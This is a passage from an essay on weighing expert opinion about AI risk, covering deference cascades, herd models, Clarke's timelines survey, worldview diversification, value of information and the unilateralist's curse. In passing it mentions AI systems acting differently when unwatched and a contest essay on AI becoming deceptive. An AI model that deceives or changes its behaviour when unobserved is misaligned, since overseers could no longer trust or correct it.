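Gregory Lewis extended his oak tree example to show how this happens. On their own, Adam is 80% sure that the tree is an oak, while Beatrice and a third equally good judge, Charlie, are each 40% sure. The average of these independent impressions is 53%. But suppose Beatrice has already talked to Adam, split the difference and started telling people 60%. Charlie, who doesn't know this, averages Adam's 80%, Beatrice's 60% and his own 40%, and gets 60%. Adam's opinion now has half the weight in Charlie's figure, when it should have a third.

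Adding more people doesn't fix this. Suppose each person who joins the discussion states the equally weighted average of their own impression and all the figures stated so far. The first person's impression keeps half the weight in every later figure, however many people join. If everyone is equally accurate and their errors are independent, the hundredth person's figure is only about as accurate as the average of three and a half separate impressions.

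If Charlie had known that Beatrice got her 60% by averaging Adam's 80% with her own impression, he could have worked out that her impression was 40% and corrected the mistake. But people rarely explain how they arrived at a figure.

The funder could make Charlie's mistake with the researcher. Suppose the researcher's colleague has an impression of 10%, moves halfway towards the researcher's 50% in log-odds, and tells the funder 25%. If she averages the log-odds of her own 5%, the researcher's 50% and the colleague's 25%, she gets 21%. She would get 15% if she used the colleague's initial impression instead. A long chain of such borrowing is a *deference cascade*, in which many stated opinions rest on a few people's assessments.

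### How a queue can go wrong

In 1992 economists published two models of how sensible people can end up copying a mistake. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes a hundred people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. They all start with the belief that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, and the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A happens to choose first.

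The first person goes to A. The second person works out that she must have had a tip for A, which cancels his own tip for B. That leaves him with the original 51% chance that A is better, so he goes to A too. He would have gone there whatever his tip was, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and faces the same decision. All hundred people end up at A, even though their tips, taken together, make it practically certain that B is better.

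Nobody in the queue reasoned badly. The second person made the best choice he could for himself, but because he didn't act on his tip, nobody behind him could learn from it. If he had followed it, the third person would have chosen B, and so would everyone after her. Banerjee calls this harm to other people the *herd externality*.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) developed a similar model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Suppose several funders decide, one after another, whether to support a new organisation that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each makes a private assessment that is right 70% of the time. They can see what earlier funders decided but not why, and they follow their own assessment if the evidence is evenly balanced.

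The third funder can infer the first two funders' assessments from their decisions. If both said yes, she should also say yes even if her own assessment is negative, because two assessments outweigh one. The fourth funder then learns nothing from her decision, so he should say yes too, as should everyone after him. This is an *informational cascade*. If the first two funders disagree, their assessments cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first.

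The chance of a cascade on the wrong answer follows from what the first two funders can do:

- Both are right with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which starts a correct cascade.
- Both are wrong with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which starts a wrong one.
- They disagree with a probability of 0.42, and the process starts again.

The cascade is therefore wrong in 0.09/0.58 of cases, or about 16%, whether ten funders follow or ten thousand. Nearly 99% of the time it has begun before the eleventh funder decides. (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch themselves assume that a person with evenly balanced evidence tosses a coin. The second decision then reveals less, and the cascade is wrong about 25% of the time.)

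A funder who ignored everybody else would be wrong 30% of the time, so each does better by following the others. But most of what the funders know then goes unused. If 25 funders published their own assessments and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

The followers can also make onlookers overconfident. Suppose the first ten funders all say yes, but only the first two decisions carried any information. An onlooker who understands this is about 84% sure that the organisation is good, while one who treats all ten decisions as independent assessments is 99.98% sure.

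Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that cascades are fragile if people understand how little evidence supports them. One negative assessment published by someone everybody trusts would then be enough to make the next funder rely on her own judgement again. She will be much harder to sway if she thinks ten people made their own assessments when they were only following others.

There is some evidence that cascades happen outside the models. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later review of this research, cites a study in which patients waiting for a kidney transplant turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so.

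Forecasts are a less obvious case, because a probability reveals more than a yes or no. If one forecaster says 70% and the next, who has found contrary evidence, says 50%, a third can see that the second found something. Chari and Kehoe (2002) discuss the same objection for investors in *On the Robustness of Herds*. In the basic model, herds disappear if investors can invest any amount instead of all or nothing. Chari and Kehoe argue that herds can still form once investors choose when to act.

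Strict cascades are therefore probably more common in decisions, such as whether to fund an organisation or take a job, than in stated probabilities. Ali and Kartik (2011) find in *Herding with Collective Preferences* that herds can also form when people care about each other's choices as well as the information behind them, as donors who follow a prominent giver might. Forecasters mostly have Charlie's problem, but rounding also makes their figures less informative. If someone's estimate rises from 9% to 12% and she says "about 10%" both times, others can't tell that she learned something.

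### What happens when people see each other's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 people factual questions and let them revise their answers over five rounds. Between rounds, some saw the average of other people's answers, some saw all the answers, and a control group saw neither.

The people who saw others' answers gave increasingly similar ones, but the group as a whole didn't become more accurate. Because the range of answers shrank, the truth tended to lie towards the edge of that range, which makes such a group less useful to an outsider. The participants also became more confident, although they had little reason to.

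When people move their estimates towards the group's average, the range can narrow until it excludes the true number. Suppose 15,000 people attended a march, and five witnesses put the number at 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 60,000 and 80,000. Their average is 40,000. If each witness moves halfway towards it, the average stays the same, but the answers now run from 25,000 to 60,000. A journalist who saw only the revised answers would rule out the true number, 15,000.

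The individual witnesses' average error did fall a little, from 27,000 to 25,000. So seeing other people's answers can help each person while making the group less informative. It can also help the group, if people who are far off revise their answers more than people who are nearly right.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola ran an experiment in 2017 in which people could revise their estimates after seeing other people's. When each participant saw the answers of an equally small number of others, the group's average became more accurate, because people with poor first answers revised them more. When everyone saw the answer of one central person, the group drifted towards that answer, whether it was good or bad. Social influence can therefore improve a group's estimates, and its effect depends largely on whether everyone is watching the same few people.

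The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied a different danger in computer models published in 2007 and 2010. The simulated researchers can do worse by communicating more, even though they share their results and not just their conclusions. They choose between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses whichever method currently looks better to her, so if they all give up on the new one, nobody produces more evidence about it.

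Pooling results makes each researcher less likely to drop a better method, but makes it more likely that they all will, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the old method works 50% of the time and the new one 55%. Ten researchers each try the new method on ten cases and permanently drop it if it works in fewer than half of the cases they know about. If they pool their results, there is about a 13% chance that all ten will drop it. If they work separately, each has a 26% chance of dropping it, but at least one will almost certainly keep using it.

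Zollman's real-world example is the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 failed to find the bacteria, and most researchers lost interest in the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s, and it turned out to be right.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later found that less communication helps only when the question is hard, for example because the two methods are nearly equal or the researchers have little data. On easier questions, well-connected groups find the right answer sooner and seldom miss it. AI safety research probably counts as hard, so a funder has some reason to support a few groups with different approaches. Zollman's models are less relevant to whether forecasters should share their probabilities, because evidence about a hypothesis can still appear after a forecaster gives up on it.

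### Whose timelines people were using

People interested in AI often ask each other about their *timelines*, meaning their forecasts of when AI will reach some advanced level. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that few of those who answered had formed their own view. People might be treating each other's timelines as separate evidence when all of them came from the same ten or so people. The community could then believe it had more or less settled the question simply because its members kept hearing the same answers.

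Evan Gaensbauer described such a case in a comment on Clarke's essay. In 2018, over a dozen people told him that AI would soon reach a certain milestone. When he asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted thought so. He talked to a couple of those trusted people, who had also heard it from others and traced it to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but hearing his prediction from over a dozen people gave Gaensbauer little more evidence than hearing it from Hassabis alone.

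Suppose the funder asks ten people for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Eight say 50%, one says 10% and one says 5%. Averaging the log-odds gives 37%. If she then learns that seven of the eight copied their 50% from the eighth, she has only three separate assessments, and averaging those the same way gives 15%. As with the followers of Goldman's guru, the seven copies add no evidence unless those people are more likely to copy someone who is right.

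Clarke also ran a survey in October 2022, reported in *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023). The 91 respondents, who were users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, named the people or sources they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. The two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Each was at least twice as common as any other answer. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy.

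Some of these people's estimates aren't separate evidence. Cotra's long report, usually called "Bio Anchors", estimates the computing power needed to train a transformative AI system through comparisons with the human brain and evolution. Karnofsky drew on the report in his widely read essays about when such AI might arrive. When Clarke grouped sources with similar assumptions or arguments, he put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the report in one cluster.

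Someone who named the first three might therefore have thought he was consulting three experts. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the three would be about as informative as 1.15 independent experts. A forecast that seems to come from another source can also rest on the same report. For example, analysts have put superforecasters' answers about computing into Cotra's model to get dates for transformative AI. A mistake in the model would affect those dates too, even though the inputs are new.

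The survey can't show how common such borrowing was, because anyone could respond and respondents didn't say how much weight they gave each source. Clarke was surprised by how many people said they relied on their own view. He suggested that these people may have been keener to respond because having your own view is "cool". He also suspected that some of the less popular sources were deferring to the popular ones, which would mean the survey understated deference.

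These results are now mainly of historical interest, because AI has advanced a great deal since 2022 and most forecasters have changed their dates. A survey today might well find many people citing *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues published two and a half years after Clarke's respondents answered. Kokotajlo and anyone who borrowed his dates would still count as separate answers, even though those answers came from one source.

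### Saying where a number came from

If everyone stated their independent impression, Charlie would have heard 80% and 40% and reached the correct 53%. The theory of cascades also supports this remedy. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their review that people eventually settle on the right choice if they can see each other's private evidence, but may never do so if they can see only each other's choices. An independent impression is much closer to that evidence than a figure that already includes other people's opinions.

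It is hard to know one's own impression, though. One AI forecaster usually states something close to theirs, to avoid feeding a deference cascade, but admits that it is difficult to separate from a view that defers to others, because talking to many people shaped the impression in the first place. Emrik, a commenter on Clarke's essay, described a subtler problem. When someone gives technical reasons why AI is a certain number of years away, the listener may believe she is responding to the reasons when she is mostly using them as an excuse to trust the speaker.

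The funder could check for this by imagining that the researcher changed his mind about AI risk without giving a reason. If her impression would then drop, it still includes some deference to him.

Forecasters who publish their own impressions, before adjusting for what others believe, can still share errors. For example, everyone who reads "Bio Anchors" carefully might miss the same flaw. An honest impression can also look reckless next to colleagues' more cautious all-things-considered beliefs, which take other people's views into account. Forecasters can reduce that risk by giving both figures and labelling them.

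Naming the people one defers to takes less effort. Clarke suggests that someone might say she put her own numbers into Cotra's model after half an hour's thought and hasn't studied its assumptions. This tells a listener which part of the estimate is her own. Clarke also offers a sentence for people who can't name anyone: "I don't have independent views and I honestly don't know who to defer to". Many people could truthfully say this, and it would stop others from counting their views as evidence.

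This works only if people remember where they got their view and are willing to say so. Gaensbauer reported that most people didn't answer when he asked. Naming sources may even increase deference to a few famous people, because their names keep being repeated. But a listener who hears five dates credited to Cotra can at least count them as one estimate, which is impossible if the dates are anonymous.

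Collecting estimates before any discussion works best when one person controls who hears what. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a referee who learns that two other journals have already rejected the paper. She will lean towards rejecting it too, although those rejections may have been mistakes. A funder can avoid this problem by not telling reviewers which other funders have turned an organisation down. Once the reviewers have written down their scores, the funder can tell them and let them revise, because the other funders may have discovered something important.

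Banerjee shows that a group might agree in advance to keep its first few members from seeing anyone else's choice. Those members would decide with less information, but everyone after them would have more. Nobody can do this for specialists who have already spent ten years reading each other's work. Having five of them write down their estimates in separate rooms would prevent copying that day, but it wouldn't undo any earlier copying.

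### Correcting for copying from the inside

A long-standing member of a community may know which members did the original work and which adopted the conclusion after hearing it from others. The forum essay *Ingroup Deference* argues that this knowledge can justify giving one's own community more or less weight than an outsider would. An insider should move towards the community's view if its members started with ordinary beliefs and changed them after doing research, and away from it if their beliefs were unusual from the beginning.

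In the essay's example, half of a population are sceptics, who start by giving some event a probability of 1/3, and half are enthusiasts, who start at 1/2. Anna has done some research. Everyone knew beforehand that it had a 10% chance of justifying an increase of 1/6, a 10% chance of justifying a decrease of 1/6 and an 80% chance of finding nothing useful. She now puts the probability at 1/2.

An outsider can't tell whether Anna is a sceptic who found something or an enthusiast who found nothing, but the second is eight times as likely. He therefore thinks there is a 1/9 chance that she found evidence that would justify raising his probability by 1/6, so he raises it by only 1/54, or about two percentage points. Insiders who know that Anna was a sceptic can raise their own probability by the full 1/6, while those who know that she was an enthusiast shouldn't change theirs at all.

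The same reasoning applies to copying. In the case of the ten people, an insider who knows that seven of them borrowed their 50% can revise the estimate from 37% to 15%. An outsider has to guess, and might either count all ten or dismiss the whole group as an echo chamber and so lose the three real assessments.

*Ingroup Deference* applies the idea to effective altruism. It recommends giving the community's views on existential risk from AI only slightly more weight than other people's, because many members were worried before much research existed and people who found the worry silly tended to leave. It gives the community's views on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth considerably more weight, because many members seem to have started with ordinary expectations and changed them after a lot of research. It gives the community's views on polyamory less weight than other people's,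 because the community attracts unconventional people and hasn't studied the subject especially carefully.

The essay admits that readers will probably disagree with these judgements, which is a serious weakness of the method. Most people like to think that their friends reached their conclusions through research and that their opponents were just following their temperament. An insider who wants to trust her community can nearly always find a flattering account of how it came to its beliefs, and the insiders who judge that account are the ones who haven't left.

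One safeguard is to ask why outsiders haven't found the same information. For example, if AI is about to cause explosive growth, investors could make money by learning why some people expect it. The essay suggests that an insider should claim an advantage only if finding out would cost outsiders more than they could expect to gain. She should also be somewhat suspicious if she agrees with her community on nearly every controversial subject, although some groups may be better at finding things out.

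A different objection, from a commenter on *Ingroup Deference*, is that effective altruists' unusual starting point may have been a good one that deserves *more* trust. They may have been open to science-fiction scenarios before doing any research, and several such scenarios have since come closer to reality. The author replied that outsiders can see this record too, so an insider needs some further reason to give it more weight than outsiders do. That reply is fair if outsiders have looked at the record, but many probably haven't.

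The funder isn't an insider, so she could ask two people who know the AI safety community well to describe, separately, where its main estimates came from and who influenced whom. Preferably, one of them would be a former member who left because the arguments didn't convince him. He may be unfair to his old colleagues, but if both accounts trace several estimates to the same person, she can be fairly confident in counting them as one.

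## From beliefs to funding and career decisions

Suppose the funder has counted the copied estimates as one, corrected for selection and settled on a 15% chance of AI catastrophe. She still can't decide what to fund from that estimate alone, because a grant's value also depends on how much it would achieve, what else the money could fund and whether she could undo the decision. Experts disagree about these too, often about all three at once.

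### Averaging chances and payoffs

A commenter on the essay *Ingroup Deference* gave this example. You think a plan has a 90% chance of working and would then earn $1,000. Experts think it has a 10% chance and would earn only $100. You trust them as much as yourself. Averaging the chances and the payoffs separately gives a 50% chance of $550, which is worth $275. But the plan is worth $900 if you are right and $10 if the experts are, which averages to $455. If the plan costs $400, you would drop it after the first calculation and go ahead after the second.

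If either your whole picture or theirs is correct, with equal probability, the plan's expected value is $455. Averaging the chance and the payoff separately ignores the connection between them. The plan is nine times as likely to work if you are right, so if it works, there is a 90% chance that you were right about the payoff too. A success would therefore bring in $910 on average, and the overall chance of success is 50%, which gives $455.

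The $275 figure would be correct if being right about the chance were independent of being right about the payoff. The four combinations of chance and payoff, worth $900, $90, $100 and $10, would then be equally likely, and their average is $275. This could happen if the chance depends on engineering and the payoff on the size of the market.

The commenter concluded that people should very rarely use all-things-considered probabilities to make decisions. That goes too far, because both calculations use a 50% chance of success. The mistake is multiplying that chance by a payoff estimated without considering what success would reveal.

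Averaging risk and risk reduction separately can also make a project look too good. Suppose the researcher thinks the risk of catastrophe is 50%, but so hard to reduce that a $10 million research programme would remove only a ten-thousandth of it. The funder thinks the risk is 5% and that the programme would remove a thousandth of it. Both therefore think the programme would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.005 percentage points. But the average risk is 27.5% and the average share removed is 0.055%, and multiplying these gives about 0.015 points, three times what either of them believes. So the funder should ask each adviser for both numbers, multiply them, and then average the results across advisers.

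### Letting worldviews bargain

Averaging expected values works only if everyone measures value in the same unit. Ngo points out that otherwise one worldview can determine the whole decision. If the funder gives 1% weight to a worldview that makes one grant a million times as valuable as any other, that grant's average value is about 10,000 times that of any other grant, and the worldviews with the remaining 99% of the weight no longer affect her choice.

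Worldviews with different values may not have a common unit for scoring options. One standard fix is to rescale each worldview's scores to the same average and spread. But the result depends on how someone divides up the options, since "go to Paris this weekend" could count as one option or be split into a dozen by day and means of transport.

Ngo proposes combining worldviews' recommendations instead of their beliefs. He imagines a parliament in which each delegate represents a worldview and has votes in proportion to how useful that worldview's advice seems. Delegates can give way on decisions they care little about in exchange for getting their way on others.

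For example, a safety delegate and a health delegate have equal influence over the funder's AI budget and her next hire. The safety delegate values winning on the budget at 10 points and winning on the hire at 1, while the health delegate values them at 1 and 10. If they toss a coin for each decision, each gets 5.5 points on average. If the safety delegate decides the budget and the health delegate decides the hire, each gets 10.

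They could also split the money. A budget usually goes to the best opportunities first, so half of it usually achieves more than half as much as the whole. If doubling a budget increases what it achieves by 41%, half the budget achieves 71% as much as the whole.

Ngo would judge a worldview by the quality of its advice rather than the accuracy of its predictions. An overconfident expert may still rank the options correctly. Someone who rejects every extreme claim will usually be right, but may miss the most important opportunity. However, there is less evidence about advice, because people mostly see the results of the advice they followed. Ngo admits this and would use predictions instead, giving credit mainly for those that were novel and pointed in the right direction.

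One critic replied that Ngo treated worldviews as if they couldn't be examined or combined. The critic argued that most worldviews are in practice local models, which support strong claims about a few topics and few claims about the rest. Two such models seldom conflict, so people can often combine their claims directly. When the models do conflict, the critic recommended finding out why each one works and where it might stop working.

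When people share only their conclusions, we can lose a lot of information that we would get by combining their evidence directly. Suppose a grant is worthwhile only if AI risk is high *and* a certain organisation is the best one working on it. Alice, Bob and Carol start at 50% on both questions. Alice and Bob each find separate evidence that the risk is high, which raises each of them to 90% on that question. Carol finds equally strong evidence about the organisation. All three now put the chance that the grant is worthwhile at 45%. Combining Alice's and Bob's evidence raises this only to 49%, because neither learned anything about the organisation, while combining Bob's and Carol's raises it to 81%.

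Ngo answered that this works for fields like economics and biology but not for broader worldviews. An environmentalist and a free-marketeer may know about different things, yet each expects the details to support their own overall view. Similarly, if Yudkowsky says that no approach will make advanced AI safe and other researchers say that one will, nobody can simply combine the two claims. Yudkowsky and the other researchers may still give nearly the same practical advice.

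By the end of the exchange the two held similar views, since Ngo agreed that looking inside a worldview works better when someone has the time. The funder can first combine the specialists' separate findings, then use bargaining only for the disagreements that remain.

Some large funders, such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), already divide money this way. *Worldview Diversification* describes how the organisation spreads its funding across four worldviews, which focus on global health and wellbeing, catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and the welfare of animals as well as people. Coefficient Giving argues that facts alone can't settle which worldview is best, and that the best opportunities within each eventually run out. It thinks smaller donors, or people with more conviction, can sensibly choose a single area.

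*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) proposes estimating the relative value of projects in different areas instead, then moving money until the last dollar does equal good in every area and every year. Say the last million dollars for animal welfare would improve the lives of a million hens, and the last million for health would save 200 people. A funder who keeps this split is treating those results as roughly equal. If the same money could help two million hens next year and she still keeps the split, she is treating each hen as worth half as much as before, even though her values haven't changed.

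Coefficient Giving doubts that any common scale exists for such comparisons. It may be right, but a fixed split still implies an exchange rate. A funder should at least calculate that rate and check that she finds it acceptable.

### When to investigate

The funder can defer to whoever seems best informed, or pay to find out more. Finding out more is worthwhile if

chance of changing the decision × gain if it changes > cost of investigating

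On a $10 million grant, a 10% chance of finding an option that is 20% better is worth

0.10 × 0.20 × $10 million = $200,000

So she should pay an analyst $50,000 to look into it, but not commission a $300,000 study. She should also count any harm from delay against doing the research.

Her uncertainty matters only if it affects what she would do. Learning whether the risk is 5% or 50% has no value for this decision if she would make the grant at any risk above 2%, but it may be worth a great deal if her threshold is 10%. Choosing correctly between close options also matters less than it feels. When two options differ in value by only 2%, even a 50% chance of changing her mind is worth $100,000 on this grant.

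Investigating might also lead her to a worse choice. If there is a 5% chance that it moves her to an option that is 20% worse, the expected benefit falls from $200,000 to $100,000. This is a good reason to defer on questions where she has poor judgement, even if she has plenty of time.

For someone giving $5,000, the same 10% chance of a 20% improvement is worth $100, or perhaps an afternoon's work. But if ten funders were each about to make a similar $10 million grant and would all use the result, the same chance could be worth up to $2 million. So investigations that nobody would do for themselves can make sense for a community, if people publish what they find.

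Sometimes the cheapest way to investigate is to make a small grant. Open Philanthropy calls this "giving to learn". It found that the opportunities it came across depended heavily on how much interest it showed in a cause, including its willingness to fund it.

A thorough investigation takes far more work than most people expect. Karnofsky (2021), in *Minimal-trust investigations*, describes suspending his trust in others and investigating a question until he can keep up with experts on a narrow part of it. He thinks most people have never done this, and he relies on trust for about 99% of his own beliefs. For example, he brushes his teeth twice a day but has never read a study on it.

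Karnofsky's main example is insecticide-treated bed nets, which he helped GiveWell investigate. A respected review of randomised trials had found that nets save 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected. He read the review and many of the trials behind it. In some trials, staff had visited homes daily or weekly to check that people were using the nets, which modern charities don't do. The latest trial had ended in 2001, and none had tested the long-lasting nets that charities now hand out. Mosquitoes might also have become resistant to the insecticide since then.

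His team collected surveys of net use, asked charities for data and visited distributions. Some people told them that malaria fell wherever nets arrived, but at least one set of figures offered as proof came from a model that already assumed nets reduce malaria.

After all this, Karnofsky thought the case for nets held up well. He estimated that people used them properly 60–80% of the time, about as often as in the trials. The investigation would have changed little if he had been deciding only whether to fund nets. But he says most such investigations left him with more doubt.

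The work can also show whom to trust. Karnofsky studies a small part of a subject, looks for people who reason well about it, and trusts them more on the rest. He wants them to be thoughtful and responsive, but they don't have to agree with him. The funder could do this with one step of the researcher's argument, such as whether safety training changes what an AI system does when nobody is watching. The test would be limited, because experts are often skilled in some parts of their field but not others, and she may misunderstand the part she has studied.

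### Deference in effective altruism

In *Deference Culture in EA*, Joey Savoie (2022) argues that people in effective altruism too often defer on big questions, such as which cause to work on, even after years of involvement. He compares two donors. John has read one book, has a settled career and gives 10% of his income to charities GiveWell recommends, which Savoie thinks is ideal. Sally has spent several hundred hours on effective altruism and works for one of its organisations. She spends several dozen hours looking into a few little-known opportunities, but then gives to the movement's standard funds because their staff know more, which Savoie thinks is a real loss.

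He recommends deferring less as you learn more, especially on questions that depend on values. A newcomer might defer on which charity is best but check whether GiveWell is the best evaluator. Someone with a year or two of experience should look into the choice of cause, and someone who has worked in the movement for years should look for weaknesses in its main views.

Sally's own donation may not justify the effort. If she gives $5,000 and has a 10% chance of finding something twice as good, 40 hours of research is worth $500 in expectation, or $12.50 an hour. Savoie's case is much stronger if Sally's findings reach other people. If they would also persuade a fund to move $500,000 to the better option, the same research is worth over $50,000.

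Commenters disagreed about whether the movement defers too much. Kokotajlo suspected that its members defer no more than law students or other groups he had known, and are just more open about it. Another commenter replied that the movement should be judged by the standards it claims to follow. Kokotajlo agreed and said he would like members to defer less on average. He had found their deference on AI timelines especially frustrating.

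Stefan Schubert thought many members defer too *little*. He said people should give their own beliefs no special weight when deciding what to do, and that even effective altruists, like other people, still favour their own opinions too much. He also thought the movement's consensus views were unusually well grounded. When someone asked him for examples, he said he couldn't demonstrate any, because whether a person deferred too little depends on which projects one thinks are effective. He was right about that, and the same problem makes Savoie's claim hard to test.

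Savoie replied that some of the movement's best organisations had gone ahead after more experienced people advised against them. He named Charity Entrepreneurship, which he co-founded, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed five months after his reply, and a jury later convicted its founder of fraud. This example shows the risk of counting a project that went against advice as a success before its outcome is known, though one case can't show that the advisers were right in general.

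Matthew Dahlhausen, a climate specialist, raised a more practical problem. GiveWell had at least ten times as many staff as the climate team at Founders Pledge, another organisation that recommends charities. But donors saw both sets of recommendations presented as about equally reliable. People who had learned to trust GiveWell might then trust much less thorough research just as much.

### A career built on other people's opinions

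In *My mistakes on the path to impact*, Denise Melchin describes how deferring badly harmed her. She joined effective altruism in 2012, shortly before starting a mathematics degree. She came to believe that people in the movement considered political work unimportant, so she gave hers up. She also stopped trying to do well in her degree, because she expected to work for one of the movement's organisations.

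In 2018 she applied for about seven research and grantmaking jobs, all at such organisations. She reached the final stage four times but got no job. Open Philanthropy offered her a three-month trial, then found that it couldn't provide a visa. She spent more than two years unemployed or underemployed. In January 2020 she became a data analyst in the British civil service, where she was much happier and soon won a promotion.

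If each of her seven applications had an independent 10% chance of success, she would have had a 52% chance of getting at least one job. With thirty applications, the chance would have been 96%. For little extra effort, a wider search would have helped protect her against a mistaken consensus about where she should work.

Much of the advice Melchin followed had changed as people repeated it. Around 2015, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours said effective altruism was short of talent. She took this to mean she could count on a job in the movement, although the organisation's written advice was to keep one's options open and have backup plans. Warnings about the dangers of starting new projects reached her as advice not to trust her own judgement, even about ordinary career choices that posed little risk to anyone else.

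She later said that deferring itself may not have been the mistake. She had asked a vague question ("what should I be doing?") and taken the answer from an even vaguer authority, "the community". She thought she should have split the question up. An adviser may know which jobs in a field are promising, but no experts were studying which ones would suit her.

This is one person's account, given in hindsight, and others may have done well by following the same advice. But it looks a lot like Gaensbauer's case, because people may have mistaken one organisation's distorted advice for the judgement of many.

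### How one large funder treats expert opinion

In a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", Open Philanthropy said it was willing to make grants that had a more than 90% chance of failing. It would value a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths as much as a certainty of preventing 500. It didn't defer to expert opinion or conventional wisdom, but it wanted to know both and thought it would be a bad sign if no experts agreed with it.

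The essay's reasoning resembles the $455 calculation. An idea that most experts dismiss is less likely to work, but other funders have probably neglected it, so a grant may achieve more if the idea succeeds. The essay's examples include Katharine McCormick, who paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill when other funders avoided it.

This doesn't apply everywhere. If 99% of pilots reject a new way of landing a plane, their disagreement suggests it is more likely to fail but doesn't make it more valuable if it works. The case for defying experts is strongest when success would be very valuable and failure would cost little more than the grant.

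Open Philanthropy still deferred to its own staff. It wanted as few decision-makers as possible, because a compromise among many people is usually sensible but rarely brilliant. In the long term, it aimed to let the best-informed staff member choose the grants in each area. The essay acknowledges that this risked leaving staff in an intellectual bubble, particularly since some were close friends with the people they funded.

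Such a funder also gets very little feedback. If its grants really have a 10% chance of success, ten in a row will fail 35% of the time. If the funder is badly overconfident and the true chance is 1%, ten in a row will fail 90% of the time. Ten failures are therefore only 2.6 times as likely if it is overconfident, which is weak evidence after what may be years of work.

*Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of Coefficient Giving's policy, partly addresses this. Staff forecast each grant's chance of success and track the results. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. It lists early support for David Baker's protein design laboratory among its successes, and Baker later shared a Nobel Prize. Its disappointments include work on genetically modifying mosquitoes, which hasn't yet saved any lives, and advocacy for pandemic preparedness,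 where most of the proposed public funding never came through. Coefficient Giving picked these examples itself, so its full record of forecasts would be more informative.

### Paying people to disagree

In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays that might change its views on AI. Entrants could address the chance of human-level AI by 2043, or the chance that people would lose control of such a system with catastrophic results, assuming it arrived by 2070. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. People within one organisation therefore disagreed as much as the funder and the researcher did.

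Two-thirds of the judges' criteria were about whether an essay changed their beliefs, and the rest were about how well it clarified the concepts. The judges stayed anonymous so that entrants couldn't tailor their essays to one judge's opinions.

The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists six winning entries, several of which argued for less worry. One put the chance that AI systems would become deceptive by default below 1%, and another argued that financial markets weren't expecting transformative AI within thirty years. Open Philanthropy separately gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a report on a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity, calling the report the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views.

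Paying critics helps correct the imbalance in arguments about AI risk, and it could be cheap. If Open Philanthropy had been planning to spend $100 million on AI, a 5% chance of making that money 5% more effective would have been worth $250,000, slightly more than the prize money.

Schukraft's announcement gives no before-and-after estimates from the judges, so outsiders can't tell how much the essays changed their minds. He notes that the judges sometimes rewarded clear arguments for conclusions they rejected, and that another panel could reasonably have picked different winners. A funder running such a contest could learn more by having the judges record their probabilities before and after reading, and any grants they would now make differently.

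### When a community needs disagreement

If everyone in a community deferred to the same consensus, each person's beliefs might be more accurate, but they might all work on the same idea. Imagine five ways to solve a research problem. The favourite has a 30% chance of working and the others have 10% each, and one researcher is enough to test each. If all five researchers work on the favourite, the community has a 30% chance of success. If they spread out, and the chances are independent, it has

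1 − 0.7 × 0.9⁴ = 54%

Four of the five are then working on something that will probably fail, but the community is much better off. In theory they could all agree on these probabilities and still divide up the work, but even Lewis conceded that good researchers may need to be overconfident. In Zollman's models, variety also helps on hard questions.

Emrik, replying to Savoie, suggested that the right amount of deference depends on a person's role. Decision-makers, such as funders, need accurate beliefs and should defer to anyone who knows better. Explorers look for ideas that others have missed, so they should partly avoid thinking like everyone else. Forecasters should produce estimates that others can safely use, which may mean reporting their own impressions. Most people play several of these roles at different times, so the funder should ask which role the researcher had in mind when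 he gave her his 50%.

Differing impressions become dangerous when any one person can take an action that nobody can reverse. Suppose ten laboratories each discover how to make a virus more contagious, and publishing the method would do serious harm. Each laboratory independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. If each acts on its own view, the chance that at least one publishes is

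1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

If they publish only when at least six of the ten favour it, the chance is about 1 in 7,000. When any one of them can publish alone, the most optimistic member decides for everybody, so the problem gets worse as the group grows. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*. Releasing a dangerous AI model for anyone to download could pose the same problem, since the developer can't take back the copies.

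Giving every member a veto isn't a good general solution, because one mistaken member can then block something beneficial. If publishing would be beneficial and each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 65% chance that at least one blocks it. A majority vote avoids both problems here, though it works less well if the laboratories all share the same mistake.

These arguments apply to acting alone, not to investigating alone. A commenter called Agrippa praised Savoie for separating the two, which discussions of deference often confuse. Looking into an unpopular idea seldom does irreversible harm, and others can use the results. Melchin confused the two when she applied warnings about risky projects to her own career. The funder can rely on her own impression when paying someone to study an unfashionable approach to AI safety, but if the work produces something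 dangerous to publish, she should ask several independent people before anyone releases it.

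## Superforecasters and AI specialists on AI risk

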